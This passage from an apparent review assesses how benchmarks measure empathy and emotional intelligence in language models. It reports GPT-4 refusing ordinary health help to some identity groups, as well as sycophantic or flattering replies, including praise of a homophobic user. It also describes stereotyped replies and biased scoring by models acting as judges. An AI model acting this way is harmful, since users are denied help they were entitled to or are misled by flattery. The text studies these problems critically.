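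The results also depended on the mood of the message. Loh and Raamkumar compared the groups by odds, the chance that a reply shows a mechanism divided by the chance that it doesn't. For emotionally ambiguous messages, such as those about surprise, the language models' odds of showing an emotional reaction were about three times those of the baselines (the human partners and the program that chose existing replies). Combining the terms of the paper's statistical model gives a ratio of nearly nine for negative messages and 2.6 for positive ones. For interpretations, which show that the person has been understood, the ratios are about 1.5 for positive messages and 0.7 for negative ones, though the uncertainty is large. If anything, the language models were less likely than the baselines to show this understanding in reply to negative messages.

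This is weak evidence about counselling because more than a thousand of the conversations began from a positive emotion such as joy or pride, the models answered only the first message, and the human partners were untrained. Combining weak and strong scores also favours stock phrases. Vicuna, which had the highest score for emotional reactions, answered a man whose wife had been abroad for two months with "I understand how you feel" and an offer to listen. One of the older systems gave a worse reply, telling him that this was awesome and that it hoped he would have a good time.

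Generic reassurance seems to be a wider problem. *CARE* (2026), which presents a system that suggests replies to volunteer counsellors, describes general models, unlike trained counsellors, as prone to generic reassurance or directive advice. Under EPITOME, directive advice scores zero, but generic reassurance scores at least one point.

The other early test asked whether a model could reason its way to better empathy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Empathy*, prompted models to think about a person's emotional state in the manner of a particular school of psychotherapy before replying. They used four schools:

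- Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) looks for unhelpful thoughts and habits.
- Dialectical behaviour therapy teaches people to tolerate and manage strong emotions.
- Person-centred therapy relies on listening without judgement and reflecting back what the person feels.
- Reality therapy looks for unmet needs and for choices that could meet them.

In response to the lonely newcomer in the example above, a model reasoning in the style of CBT might look for a belief such as "nobody here would want to know me". A model reasoning in the style of reality therapy might start from the need for company and ask what the person could do next weekend. Without such reasoning, the models' replies were mostly exploratory. The balance among the three mechanisms therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a score obtained with one prompt may not describe the model in general.

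Later researchers built similar reasoning into training. *Empathy-R1* (2025) has a model work through the person's emotion and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants, and then a strategy for the reply. But the benefit of explicit reasoning is unclear. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) trained models to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT, with and without written reasoning. For models trained to imitate example replies, reasoning raised the average therapeutic empathy score by 0.35 from 4.72. For models trained on comparisons of better and worse replies, which scored highest overall, it made no significant difference (5.68 with reasoning and 5.76 without).

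### Newer benchmarks

*PsyEval* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests empathy alongside other skills that a mental health professional needs. Its 1,610 items are 880 multiple-choice questions about mental health and crisis response, 630 diagnostic tasks, and 100 requests for help from a Chinese counselling website. Only the requests for help test empathy. Twelve models, all now old, had to answer them as a professional would, and GPT-4 scored the replies on the EPITOME measures. In a small check, GPT-4's ratings had been close to people's.

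This design has two problems. GPT-4 was one of the 12 models, so it marked its own replies. The prompt also gave the model a sequence of support strategies to follow, and choosing a strategy is arguably the hard part of counselling. The benchmark is more informative about knowledge. GPT-4 answered 68% of the questions from medical licensing exams correctly and no other model reached 50%, but a model could do well on those questions without being able to comfort anyone.

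CounselBench (2025) also tests single replies. Its prompt, given in *CARE-MH* (2026), tells the model to answer a post as a professional therapist and to assume no further interaction. This makes explorations hard to score, because nobody will answer the questions. Rewarding questions would favour replies that give the person less help, but ignoring them would overlook a habit that counsellors need. *CARE-MH* also scores CounselBench's replies with the measures of two other benchmarks, MentalBench and MentalChat16K, to try to make results comparable. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), experts and LLM judges score replies from nine models on cognitive and affective criteria.

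Other recent tests do not score empathy separately. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation. Three LLM judges scored 20 models and ranked them almost identically. The leading models were statistically tied.

Criteria written for a particular conversation can reward a question in one case and a direct answer in another. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. It criticises most earlier evaluations for using broad, predefined criteria and focusing on emergencies. Some tests are designed specifically for emergencies, such as the one Transluce ran on 77 model variants in August 2026. HEART and tests based on the ESConv support dialogues score longer conversations.

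### Scoring a whole therapy session

Few studies have tested a model in a live therapy session, which requires more than one good reply. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes one such study, led by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University. Sixty-five students with problems such as worrying, perfectionism or anxiety about presentations each had a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot, exchanging 49 messages on average. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot when to move from getting acquainted to defining the problem, trying a technique and closing.

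Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists. It covers general skills, such as warmth and understanding, and skills specific to CBT, such as helping a client examine a belief. The maximum is 66 points, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions.

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* compares a chatbot with human therapists by pooling earlier studies that used the same scale. After adjustment, the therapists averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Against the six studies of high methodological quality, the chatbot trailed by only 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant. Against five of medium quality, it led by 0.52. Its overall deficit must therefore come mostly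 from the remaining studies, so the average gap is not very reliable.

The chatbot scored better than the human therapists on general skills, including communicating empathy and validating feelings. It was weaker at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding the client towards discovering something, and adapting its technique to the person, which a test of empathy alone would not have measured.

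The comparison has other weaknesses. The raters knew they were judging a chatbot, and they scored text on a scale meant for audio or video. The human scores came from other studies, whose clients may have had more serious problems. Herbener also points out that the scale may not capture sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users too much. A client might find constant agreement warm, but therapy often requires questioning a client's beliefs.

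Smaller studies found similar weaknesses. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), researchers used a model to recreate peer counsellors' CBT sessions, and three clinical psychologists helped evaluate them. The model kept to CBT's structure but showed less understanding than the peer counsellors, who adapted the method to the person. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) reports that 75 mental health professionals and trainees preferred a human therapist's CBT transcript to a chatbot's. They read only one transcript of each kind, so their preference may reflect those two sessions more than general differences between chatbots and therapists.

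### Empathy as a means to a clinical goal

Therapists use empathy in the hope that it will eventually help clients feel better. A client who feels understood is more likely to describe something shameful or to try an exercise that frightens them. Researchers can also measure clients' improvement directly. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but comparing it with a waiting list doesn't show how much of the benefit came from empathy.

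Sharma and colleagues justify scoring the empathy in a reply partly by citing research that links empathy to good outcomes in therapy. They add that asking distressed people for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. But an average link doesn't mean that a higher-scoring reply is always better for the client. Suppose a client says that all his colleagues despise him. The reply "That must be so painful, and I'm heartbroken for you" would earn full marks for reactions and interpretations. It might also strengthen his belief, when the therapist ought to help him test whether it is true.

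A scoring rule for therapy therefore has to account for the purpose of the empathy. The Cognitive Therapy Scale partly does this, because warmth earns only some of the points and the rest depend on using the method well. EPITOME's total rises with every expression of empathy, whatever happens next. This is a reasonable simplification on a peer support forum, where people come to talk about how they feel and the average reply scores about 1 out of 6.

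EPITOME's scoring is much less reasonable for a general assistant. Suppose a user pastes in an error message and asks why her program won't run. A reply that only identifies the missing bracket scores 0, because EPITOME treats purely factual replies as unempathetic. "I'm so sorry. That must be really frustrating. Are you feeling anxious about a deadline?" could score 6 without fixing anything. A developer who trained a model to maximise this score would teach it to ask about users' feelings even when they only want a pancake recipe.

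Leaving empathy out of all practical requests would be a mistake too. A man might ask for a soup recipe for his father, who is having chemotherapy and can't keep much down. A short expression of sympathy would be welcome, but the most considerate question is probably whether his father can manage dairy. EPITOME would give that little or no credit, because the question is about food rather than feelings.

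## What do emotional intelligence tests measure?

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Tests of it cover offices, families and friendships as well as illness and distress, which could make them a better guide to how a general assistant treats people. But researchers use the name for three different tasks, and a model could do well on one and badly on the others. For example, if a man's flatmate has moved out without saying goodbye, a researcher could ask a model what the man probably feels, tell the model to imagine being the man and rate how upset it is, or give it a message from the man and score its reply.

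### Knowing what someone feels

Psychologists often test emotional knowledge with multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave this test and four others to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Two of the tests involve identifying what a person feels, and the other three involve deciding what to do about a feeling, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for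 people.

The human average of 56% comes from the studies that first validated the tests. Most of their participants were university students, so it may not be typical of adults in general. The questions were available online, and the models may have seen some of them in training. A second experiment partly addresses this. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people each took one new version and its original. The new versions were as difficult as the originals, and scores on the two correlated at 0.46. Memorised answers can't easily explain how ChatGPT-4 wrote equally difficult tests, although it had just worked through the original questions and the researchers had corrected its mistakes.

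The answer keys come mostly from expert judgement and psychological theory. On the test about managing other people's emotions, for instance, the key follows a theory of conflict management on when to compromise and when to give way. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists recommend, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on those recommendations.

Williams and Rosman compared GPT-4o with psychology students on the same test of emotion understanding, and also tried two other tests. One used short stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect scores, but the best human group in the comparison was British eight-year-olds, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with adults. The other test used pictures of facial expressions. Skill with written stories evidently did not carry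 over to this test, and the models' results differed widely. GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised only 6% of the happy faces.

*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 400 handwritten questions, in English and Chinese, intended to require more than recognising familiar patterns. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and the narrator has just received an F on a hard test. The right answer is pride, but models tended to choose disappointment. Half the questions test understanding. A model gets credit on these only if it picks both the right emotion and the right cause, so random guessing scores about 3%. The other half test application by asking for the best thing to do or say, and guessing scores about 24%.

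GPT-4 did best, scoring 59.75% on understanding and 75.5% on application in English. It scored lowest, at 50%, on questions about how the same event looks to different people. Forty-eight people answered a sample of the questions, and their average was slightly above GPT-4's. These models are old, and the newer ones that Schlegel and colleagues tested scored well above the human averages on similar tests.

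The application questions come closest to conversation. In one, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The models preferred an apology and a promise to improve, but the correct answer in the key is a light joke in return. Four annotators set the key and agreed closely (kappa of 0.85). But the writers had reworked any question with two equally good answers, which removed situations where sensible people would disagree about what to say. The questions are also multiple choice, and picking a reply from a list is easier than writing one. GIEBench, a benchmark about group identity, has the same limitation.

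### Asking a model about its own feelings

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, took a different approach with EmotionBench. They collected 428 situations that psychologists had used to provoke eight negative emotions: anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear and embarrassment. The test has three steps:

1. The model fills in a standard mood questionnaire, rating ten positive words such as "inspired" and ten negative ones such as "upset" from 1 to 5. Each set of ten gives a total between 10 and 50.
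2. The researchers describe a situation and tell the model to imagine being in it.
3. The model fills in the questionnaire again, and the researchers compare the two sets of totals.

A total of 1,266 people did the same. The table shows average scores before and after the situations. The "after" scores were calculated from the average changes that Huang and colleagues report.

| | Positive mood, before | Positive mood, after | Negative mood, before | Negative mood, after |
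|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |

GPT-4's scores initially indicated an almost perfect mood, then changed far more than people's did. GPT-3.5 looks unresponsive if one compares changes, because its negative score barely changed. But that score started high and ended closer to the human result than GPT-4's did. Which model seems more human therefore depends on whether one compares changes or final scores.

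The models differed most clearly from people on one kind of jealousy. People felt worse when they imagined buying something and then learning that an acquaintance had paid much less for it, whereas the GPT and LLaMA models reported less negative emotion than before they were given the scenario. Huang and colleagues interpret this as pleasure at the other person's good luck, but the models may simply have learned to express goodwill.

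Huang and colleagues present EmotionBench as a test of empathy, but its misfortunes happen to the character the model plays, so there is usually nobody to empathise with. The test also can't separate feeling from knowledge, because a model that may reply only with numbers can do well by estimating what a person would report. The researchers got similar averages with different question orders and instructions, which suggests that the answers are stable but not that they describe a feeling.

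Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 eight questionnaires that ask about agreement with statements such as "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person", rather than directly about current emotions. Only the depression scores changed significantly after the situations. They conclude that the model couldn't connect situations that provoke the same emotion. However, some of these questionnaires ask about lasting tendencies, and an argument with a classmate shouldn't change a person's answers to those much.

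The low affective empathy that Williams and Rosman reported also comes from a self-report questionnaire. Their contrast between high cognitive and low affective empathy therefore compares how accurately a model answers questions about other people with how readily it claims to have feelings. Neither part of the study had a model reply to anyone.

### Scoring replies in role-play

EQ-Bench began as a test of knowledge and now tests models' replies. In the first version, from 2023, a model read a short, tense dialogue and estimated how strongly a character felt several emotions. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *AttuneBench* that this version's results correlated strongly with general reasoning benchmarks, which makes it unclear whether the test isolated emotional intelligence.

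The current version, EQ-Bench 3, uses role-play. It has 45 scenarios, most with pre-written user messages over three turns. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares models' responses in pairs on eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model validated or challenged the person as appropriate. The last criterion is an improvement on EPITOME, the coding scheme from peer support, which gives no credit for a well-judged challenge. The Bradley–Terry model turns the judge's choices into Elo scores. A separate set of ratings, for traits such as warmth and compliance, doesn't affect the ranking.

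The latest scores on LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page are 1,586 for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 1,585 for Grok 4.1, both from xAI. First place means little because the page lists only these two models, and a one-point lead corresponds to a 50.1% chance of winning a comparison. The user's messages in the test are also mostly written in advance, so a model that says something hurtful in its first reply will usually get the same second message as one that says something kind.

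### Recognition and reply in EmotionQueen

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EmotionQueen*, scored recognition and reply separately, so their benchmark can show how the two relate. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 statements of the kind a user might make, divided equally among achievements, family and friends, health, money, and accidents. About 70% are negative. There are four tasks:

- **Key event.** The user mentions meeting an old classmate on the way to buy medicine. The model should ask about the medicine.
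- **Mixed event.** The user has been promoted but will have to work further from home. The model should respond to both.
- **Implicit emotion.** The user has been busy with work all day. The model should ask whether they feel overwhelmed.
- **Intention.** The model should work out what the user needs and offer specific help.

GPT-4 also judged the answers, giving each one two marks of 0 or 1. The PASS mark is for recognising the event, emotion or intention, and the WIN mark is for an empathetic reply to it. Suppose a user visited her sick mother in hospital and then went to the supermarket. A model that identifies the hospital visit as the key event earns the PASS mark. Replying "Is your mother okay?" also earns it the WIN mark, but replying "Everyone's mother gets sick eventually" does not.

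The table gives the percentage of answers that earned each mark, for six of the 11 models. All of them are now old.

| Model | PASS, all tasks | WIN, all tasks | PASS, implicit emotion | WIN, implicit emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 98.5 | 88.3 | 99.1 | 92.5 |
| Claude 2 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 100.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97.1 | 75.7 | 99.1 | 66.7 |
| Falcon-180B | 97.6 | 56.8 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
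| GPT-3.5 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 21.5 |
| BLOOM-7B | 48.7 | 8.8 | 78.5 | 4.8 |

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B recognised emotions almost equally well, but LLaMA2-70B gave a good reply far more often, a difference that recognition scores alone would not show. In the implicit emotion task, GPT-3.5 recognised the emotion every time but replied well to about one statement in five.

Chen and colleagues go further and say that the two scores are almost uncorrelated, but their overall results don't support this. The correlation is about 0.88 across all 11 models, and still 0.74 without BLOOM-7B, the weakest. Models that are poor at recognition also reply poorly. Among the better models, recognition scores stop being informative because nearly all of them are close to 100. Some of the questions are also very easy. In one example from the implicit emotion task, the user says they have been feeling anxious,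 and the correct answer is anxiety.

The WIN mark has its own problems because it rewards a particular kind of reply in each task. In the mixed event task, a warm reply about only one of the two events scores 0. Chen and colleagues use the same statement, about being busy with work all day, to illustrate two tasks. In the implicit emotion task, the good reply asks whether the user feels overwhelmed, while in the intention task it asks whether they have eaten and offers to order food. Either could be right, depending on the person, but the statement doesn't indicate which reply they would want.

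Replies were limited to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Chen and colleagues defend the limit by noting that replies averaged 52.3 tokens, but the limit would have lowered that average by cutting off longer replies. The limit also makes the test unlike ordinary use. ChatGPT's replies to patients on Reddit, for example, were nearly three times as long on average. A short limit favours models that get to the point quickly, and it can't show whether a model would have added something helpful or weakened a kind opening with a long list of advice.

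Three volunteers, all from a pool of female graduate students in psychology, checked the scores GPT-4 gave as judge. Chen and colleagues explain this choice by citing a "common perception" that women pay more attention to detail, particularly in emotional matters. Three people with such similar backgrounds may agree with one another more than users in general would. The researchers also replaced any statement the volunteers disagreed about too much, so the correlation of 0.991 between GPT-4's scores and theirs excludes the most debatable cases.

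GPT-4 wrote the statements, judged the replies and was also one of the models tested. It finished fifth, so bias towards its own replies doesn't seem to have decided the ranking. First place depended on whether the prompt included a sample answer written by a person. With the sample, which was used for the main results, LLaMA2-70B beat Claude 2 by 93.4 to 93.1 on the average of the two scores. Without it, Claude 2 led by 92.2 to 92.0.

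### Do the scores predict how a model treats a person?

The best evidence on this comes from *AttuneBench*, which uses real conversations. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with models about subjects including money, politics, friends and hobbies. They recorded their own emotions, described how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave, and wrote the reply they would have preferred at each turn. Eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then tried to predict these records and drafted their own replies.

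The models did poorly at naming the participants' emotions. Lubrano and colleagues scored exact matches with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed emotions. Ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. These scores can't be compared directly with the 81% on the human tests, because here the models had to choose from 20 overlapping words and say when an emotion occurred. But they suggest that a real person's feelings are much harder to identify than those of a character in a short story written to have one right answer.

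Predicting preferences separated the models better. Participants compared three versions of each reply, and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly predicted which of two versions they preferred 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models ranked the versions in a way that, on average, ran slightly against participants' preferences. Most models did no better overall when they also received the participant's mood and psychological profile.

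Qwen 2.5 72B shows the gap between recognising emotion and replying well most clearly. It was among the best at judging how well a whole conversation had gone, but it came last at predicting preferences, and its drafted replies scored lowest. In the words of the AttuneBench website, Qwen "understands the conversation, but struggles to express that understanding". A single LLM judge, Mistral Large, scored the drafts and was also one of the 11 models tested, so the scores partly reflect the kinds of replies it tends to rate highly. Still, the draft scores correlated only weakly with every other measure, at 0.25 or less. This weak relationship matters more than the exact ranking of models, because there were only 11 participants.

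Schlegel and colleagues defend tests of emotional knowledge by arguing that a model must reason accurately about emotions before people can experience it as empathetic. They add that a model that fails such a test may lack what it needs to do any good. This is reasonable, because a model that mistakes grief for relief will reply well only by luck. In EmotionQueen, no model combined poor recognition with good replies, but the scoring partly guarantees this because the WIN mark depends on responding to the right event or feeling. A low score is therefore a warning, but a model with a high score may still reply badly for other reasons.

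*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a blog post about the same study, offers a bolder defence. People often understand others less well than they could because they are tired or the truth is uncomfortable. The post argues that a model, by contrast, can perform at its best in every interaction. If so, its test score should be a good guide to its ordinary behaviour.

The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In *AttuneBench*, the models' accuracy in describing the behaviour in a reply fell from 0.866 early in conversations to 0.832 near the end. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that models' descriptions of themselves often failed to match the advice they gave. Emotional intelligence tests also make it obvious that feelings are the subject, which ordinary requests often don't. Someone might ask for help with a spreadsheet formula and mention in passing that her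 boss shouted at her about it this morning. A model may detect that she is upset, but it still has to choose whether to say so, and she may only want a working formula.

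## Does a model's empathy depend on who the person is?

Models respond differently to the same message depending on details about the sender, such as nationality, religion or education. The size of the difference varies greatly between models. Some difference can be appropriate, since a doctor and a schoolchild may need the same bad news put in different ways.

Some researchers ask a model to guess a group's opinions, and others tell it to play a member of a group. The studies most informative about ordinary use compare a model's replies to people who differ only in identity.

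### Guessing a group's opinions

*GIEBench* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has 999 multiple-choice questions about 97 identities. They fall into 11 categories, including nationality, age, faith, education, income and political party. Wang and colleagues built and ran the test in four steps:

1. They took controversial questions from debating websites and Wikipedia, and had GPT-4 write more.
2. Five annotators decided whether people with a given identity would answer yes or no. They settled disagreements by discussion, and dropped any topic that offended one of them.
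3. GPT-4 wrote four answers to each question, only one of which matched the annotators' label.
4. The model under test reads the question and picks the best of the four answers.

In one question, a gay user asks whether homosexuals should have the same legal rights as heterosexuals. The correct answer says "absolutely". The other three give traditional values as a reason for treating people differently.

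Each question comes with three prompts. One gives no identity, another states the user's identity, and the third states it and tells the model to choose the answer that best fits the user's position and values. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, got right in four of the categories and overall. Guessing would score 25%.

| Category | No identity | Identity only | Identity and instruction |
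|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 11.0 | 69.0 | 96.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 84.1 | 84.1 | 92.7 |
| Country | 13.4 | 19.6 | 67.0 |
| Education | 30.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 |
| All 11 categories | 34.8 | 53.7 | 78.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand the views of different groups but don't show those groups equal empathy unless told to. They argue that most empathy tests cover only universal feelings such as sadness, even though a person's identity affects how they experience events. They also argue that the usual training methods treat disagreement among people as noise, which pushes a model towards an average view. People whose views are far from that average may find the model less empathetic.

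This is a good argument for testing models with more kinds of people, but it doesn't justify the scoring rule. The prompt that gives only the identity also includes an instruction to be "as objective as possible", and no instruction to take the user's side. A model that follows it by picking the most balanced answer loses the point. The rise from 53.7% to 78.6% may therefore show only that the model gave the kind of answer the scoring rule rewards once it was instructed to.

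The scores in individual categories are also hard to interpret as empathy. Homosexuality is the only identity under sexual orientation, and GPT-4-turbo scored 84.1% there without being told who was asking, presumably because its answers favoured equal rights anyway. On education, it did poorly even with the instruction, perhaps because people with a master's degree have no shared opinion to predict.

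The answer key stereotypes people by giving everyone in a group the same opinion. Wang and colleagues don't report asking members of the groups for their opinions. They did test the effect of changing the user's identity while keeping the question and answers the same. GPT-4 got every question about extraverts right, but when the prompt said that the user was an introvert, it chose the extraverts' answer only 7.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues take such drops as a sign that the model understands how groups differ. The results also show how much the model inferred from one word. On questions about supporters of a Communist Party, GPT-4 still chose the Communist answer 91.2% of the time when the user belonged to the Democratic Party, although many Democrats don't hold Communist views.

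Cognitive empathy requires understanding a particular person, but GIEBench gives the model only a group label and a question. It also equates understanding with agreement, because the correct answer always agrees with the user's presumed view, whether or not that view is true. The answer options don't let the model show that it understands an opinion it doesn't share. The benchmark is better described as a test of whether a model knows what annotators think a group believes and will endorse that belief.

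### Rating the feelings of one's own group and others

Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with members of other groups and to judge their emotions as less intense. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) test whether models reproduce this pattern. For example, they might tell a model that it is a white person, show it a Black person's account of feeling sad after dozens of job rejections, and ask it to rate that person's sadness from 0 to 100. They then change either identity and ask again.

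The accounts describe 6,050 real events reported by crowdworkers and cover 12 emotions. The identities were 21 nationalities, five religions and 18 names for four racial or ethnic groups. Four open models each answered about 37 million prompts.

For each pairing, let $m_{p,x}$ be the average rating across all events when the model plays someone from group $p$ and the person in the account is from group $x$. Hou and colleagues standardise these averages, using their overall mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then compare pairings within a group with pairings across groups:

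$$z_{p,x} = \frac{m_{p,x} - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \delta = \bar{z}_{\text{same group}} - \bar{z}_{\text{different groups}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means the model gives higher ratings to people from the group it is playing. An invented example with two groups shows what $\delta$ does not measure.

| | Person from group A | Person from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing A | 72 | 70 |
| Model playing B | 69 | 71 |

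The same-group ratings average 71.5 and the others 69.5, a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale. The four ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.12, so $\delta$ is 2/1.12, or about 1.8. If the ratings were ten times as spread out, the difference would be 20 points and $\delta$ would still be 1.8. A high $\delta$ therefore means that group membership accounts for much of the variation in the ratings, even if that variation is very small.

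Multiplying $\delta$ by $\sigma$ converts it back into points. The next table gives the approximate points in brackets for the standard prompt. The conversion is rough because the published $\sigma$ also covers people with no stated group, whom $\delta$ leaves out.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 (27) | 2.40 (29) | 1.97 (37) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 (5) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3) |
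| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

Llama-3.1-8B has a large gap by either measure. For race or ethnicity, the 70B Llama model's $\delta$ is more than a third of the 8B model's, but its gap in points is only about 3% of the 8B model's. Hou and colleagues tested whether the gaps could be due to chance by shuffling the groups 10,000 times. Most gaps were too large to be explained by chance, but the 70B model's gap for religion was not. A gap of under one point can be statistically reliable and still be too small for a user to notice.

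It is also unclear whether the bias is the model's own or that of the person it plays. Among the nationalities, Llama-3.1-8B gave its lowest rating when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's feelings, and it rated Russians low when it played a Ukrainian. It may have been predicting, as prompted, how people in a war see the other side. Instructions to stick strictly to the assigned identity raised the nationality $\delta$ from 2.40 to 3.78. Hou and colleagues don't think models can empathise, and use the ratings as an indirect measure of the prejudice models have learned.

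A general assistant normally has no assigned race or nationality, so the result matters most for products that give a chatbot a character. It is less informative about how an assistant treats its users.

### Replies to users who say who they are

*The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined replies directly. It inserted 65 identities into each of three messages, covering race, religion, wealth, body size, disability and several hateful ideologies. In one message, the user has health problems and worries about how people will treat them. In another, the user insults the chatbot, admits to low self-esteem and asks for a compliment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, answered each version with and without an instruction to be empathetic.

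GPT-3.5 responded about as warmly to an anti-Muslim user as to a Muslim one, and to a homophobic user as to a gay one. It told the homophobic user, who was feeling low, that they seemed strong and had the courage to stand up for themselves. It advised a xenophobic patient to look for culturally sensitive care.

Cuadra and colleagues found that both models almost always condemned hateful identities by default, but often failed to when instructed to be empathetic. In one test, they took a Reddit post by a young man who saw no point in life, and they added that he was a Nazi. GPT-3.5 acknowledged his doubts and condemned Nazism by default, but only offered sympathy when instructed to be empathetic.

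Cuadra and colleagues regard this as indiscriminate empathy. But a model can sympathise with a depressed Nazi without endorsing his politics, and a counsellor might reasonably leave the politics for later. Praising the homophobic user's courage is harder to defend, because the message gave no sign of courage and said little about the user beyond the prejudice. A scoring rule for such cases would need to separate concern for a person's feelings from approval of their views.

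GPT-4 instead refused to help some users. When the user with health worries was neurodivergent, depressed or fat, it said that it was really sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to a professional. A "neurotypical" (not neurodivergent) user got 222 words with six practical steps. GPT-4 also refused a user who identified as "confederate", so the refusals weren't limited to disadvantaged groups. Each model answered each version of a message only once, and answers vary from run to run, so repeating the test might produce refusals for different identities.

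An automated empathy score could easily miss this. Cuadra and colleagues also ran the EPITOME classifier on 65 replies from GPT-4 to the young man's post without an added identity. Of these replies, 61 were the same refusal or close variants of it, and they got full marks for emotional reactions because they included "I'm really sorry". The other four gave practical steps without an apology and got half marks. If a model refused one group and helped another, its replies to the group it refused could score higher.

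Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, used many more combinations of user traits. They attached 315 user profiles, each made from some or all of age, gender and culture, to 300 real accounts of emotional experiences. Four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, named the emotion and wrote a reply, which the EPITOME classifier scored. Malik and colleagues call naming the emotion affective empathy and writing the reply cognitive empathy, which differs from the usual meanings of those terms.

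When a profile contained only one attribute, users from Confucian cultures received lower scores on both tasks than any other group. But the effect of an attribute often shrank when the profile contained others. Saying only that a user was 55 or older lowered LLaMA-3-70B's explorations score by 0.67 on the 2-point scale. When the profile could also include gender and culture, the effect of age was almost zero. Tests that mention a single attribute may exaggerate how much it matters, since real users have an age, a gender and a culture at once.

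The wording of the replies followed stereotypes. "Filial" and "piety" were typical of LLaMA-3-70B's replies to users from Confucian cultures, "señora" of its replies to women, and "gender" of its replies to non-binary users. Malik and colleagues found that replies to users from some cultures focused on the culture at the expense of the emotion. Someone whose brother broke her bicycle probably wants a reply about that, whatever her background.

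The same study compared the models' emotion predictions with research on real people and found only a loose match. The models attributed more anger and fear to younger users, as the research suggests, but didn't reproduce the high levels of anger that surveys report in African-Islamic cultures. Their predictions also matched the users' own emotion labels only 12% to 18% of the time, so most of the predictions behind these differences were wrong.

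### Explaining a diagnosis to different patients

*The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write a short speech telling a patient about a diagnosis. The 156 versions varied the patient's age, gender, education and region of origin, and the illness: obesity, pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease or chronic heart disease. The two models then rated all the speeches from 1 to 3 for affective and cognitive empathy, in the usual senses of those terms.

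Cognitive empathy was high for every group, at about 2.8 to 3.0. Affective empathy varied more:

- **Illness.** Speeches about Alzheimer's disease scored between 2.2 and 3.0, depending on the writer and the judge. Those about heart disease scored between 1.6 and 2.3.
- **Education.** Patients with a medical degree received less affective empathy than patients who had not gone beyond high school.
- **Age.** Children and older adults received more than middle-aged patients, but only when GPT-4o was the judge.
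- **Region and gender.** The judges' scores showed no significant differences.

In a small check, four members of the research team rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. They found significantly less affective empathy in the speeches for African women than in those for European women, a difference that neither model's ratings had shown. The finding needs repeating because it comes from a few dozen ratings and was one of several comparisons. Still, it means that equal scores from a model acting as judge are not good evidence of equal treatment.

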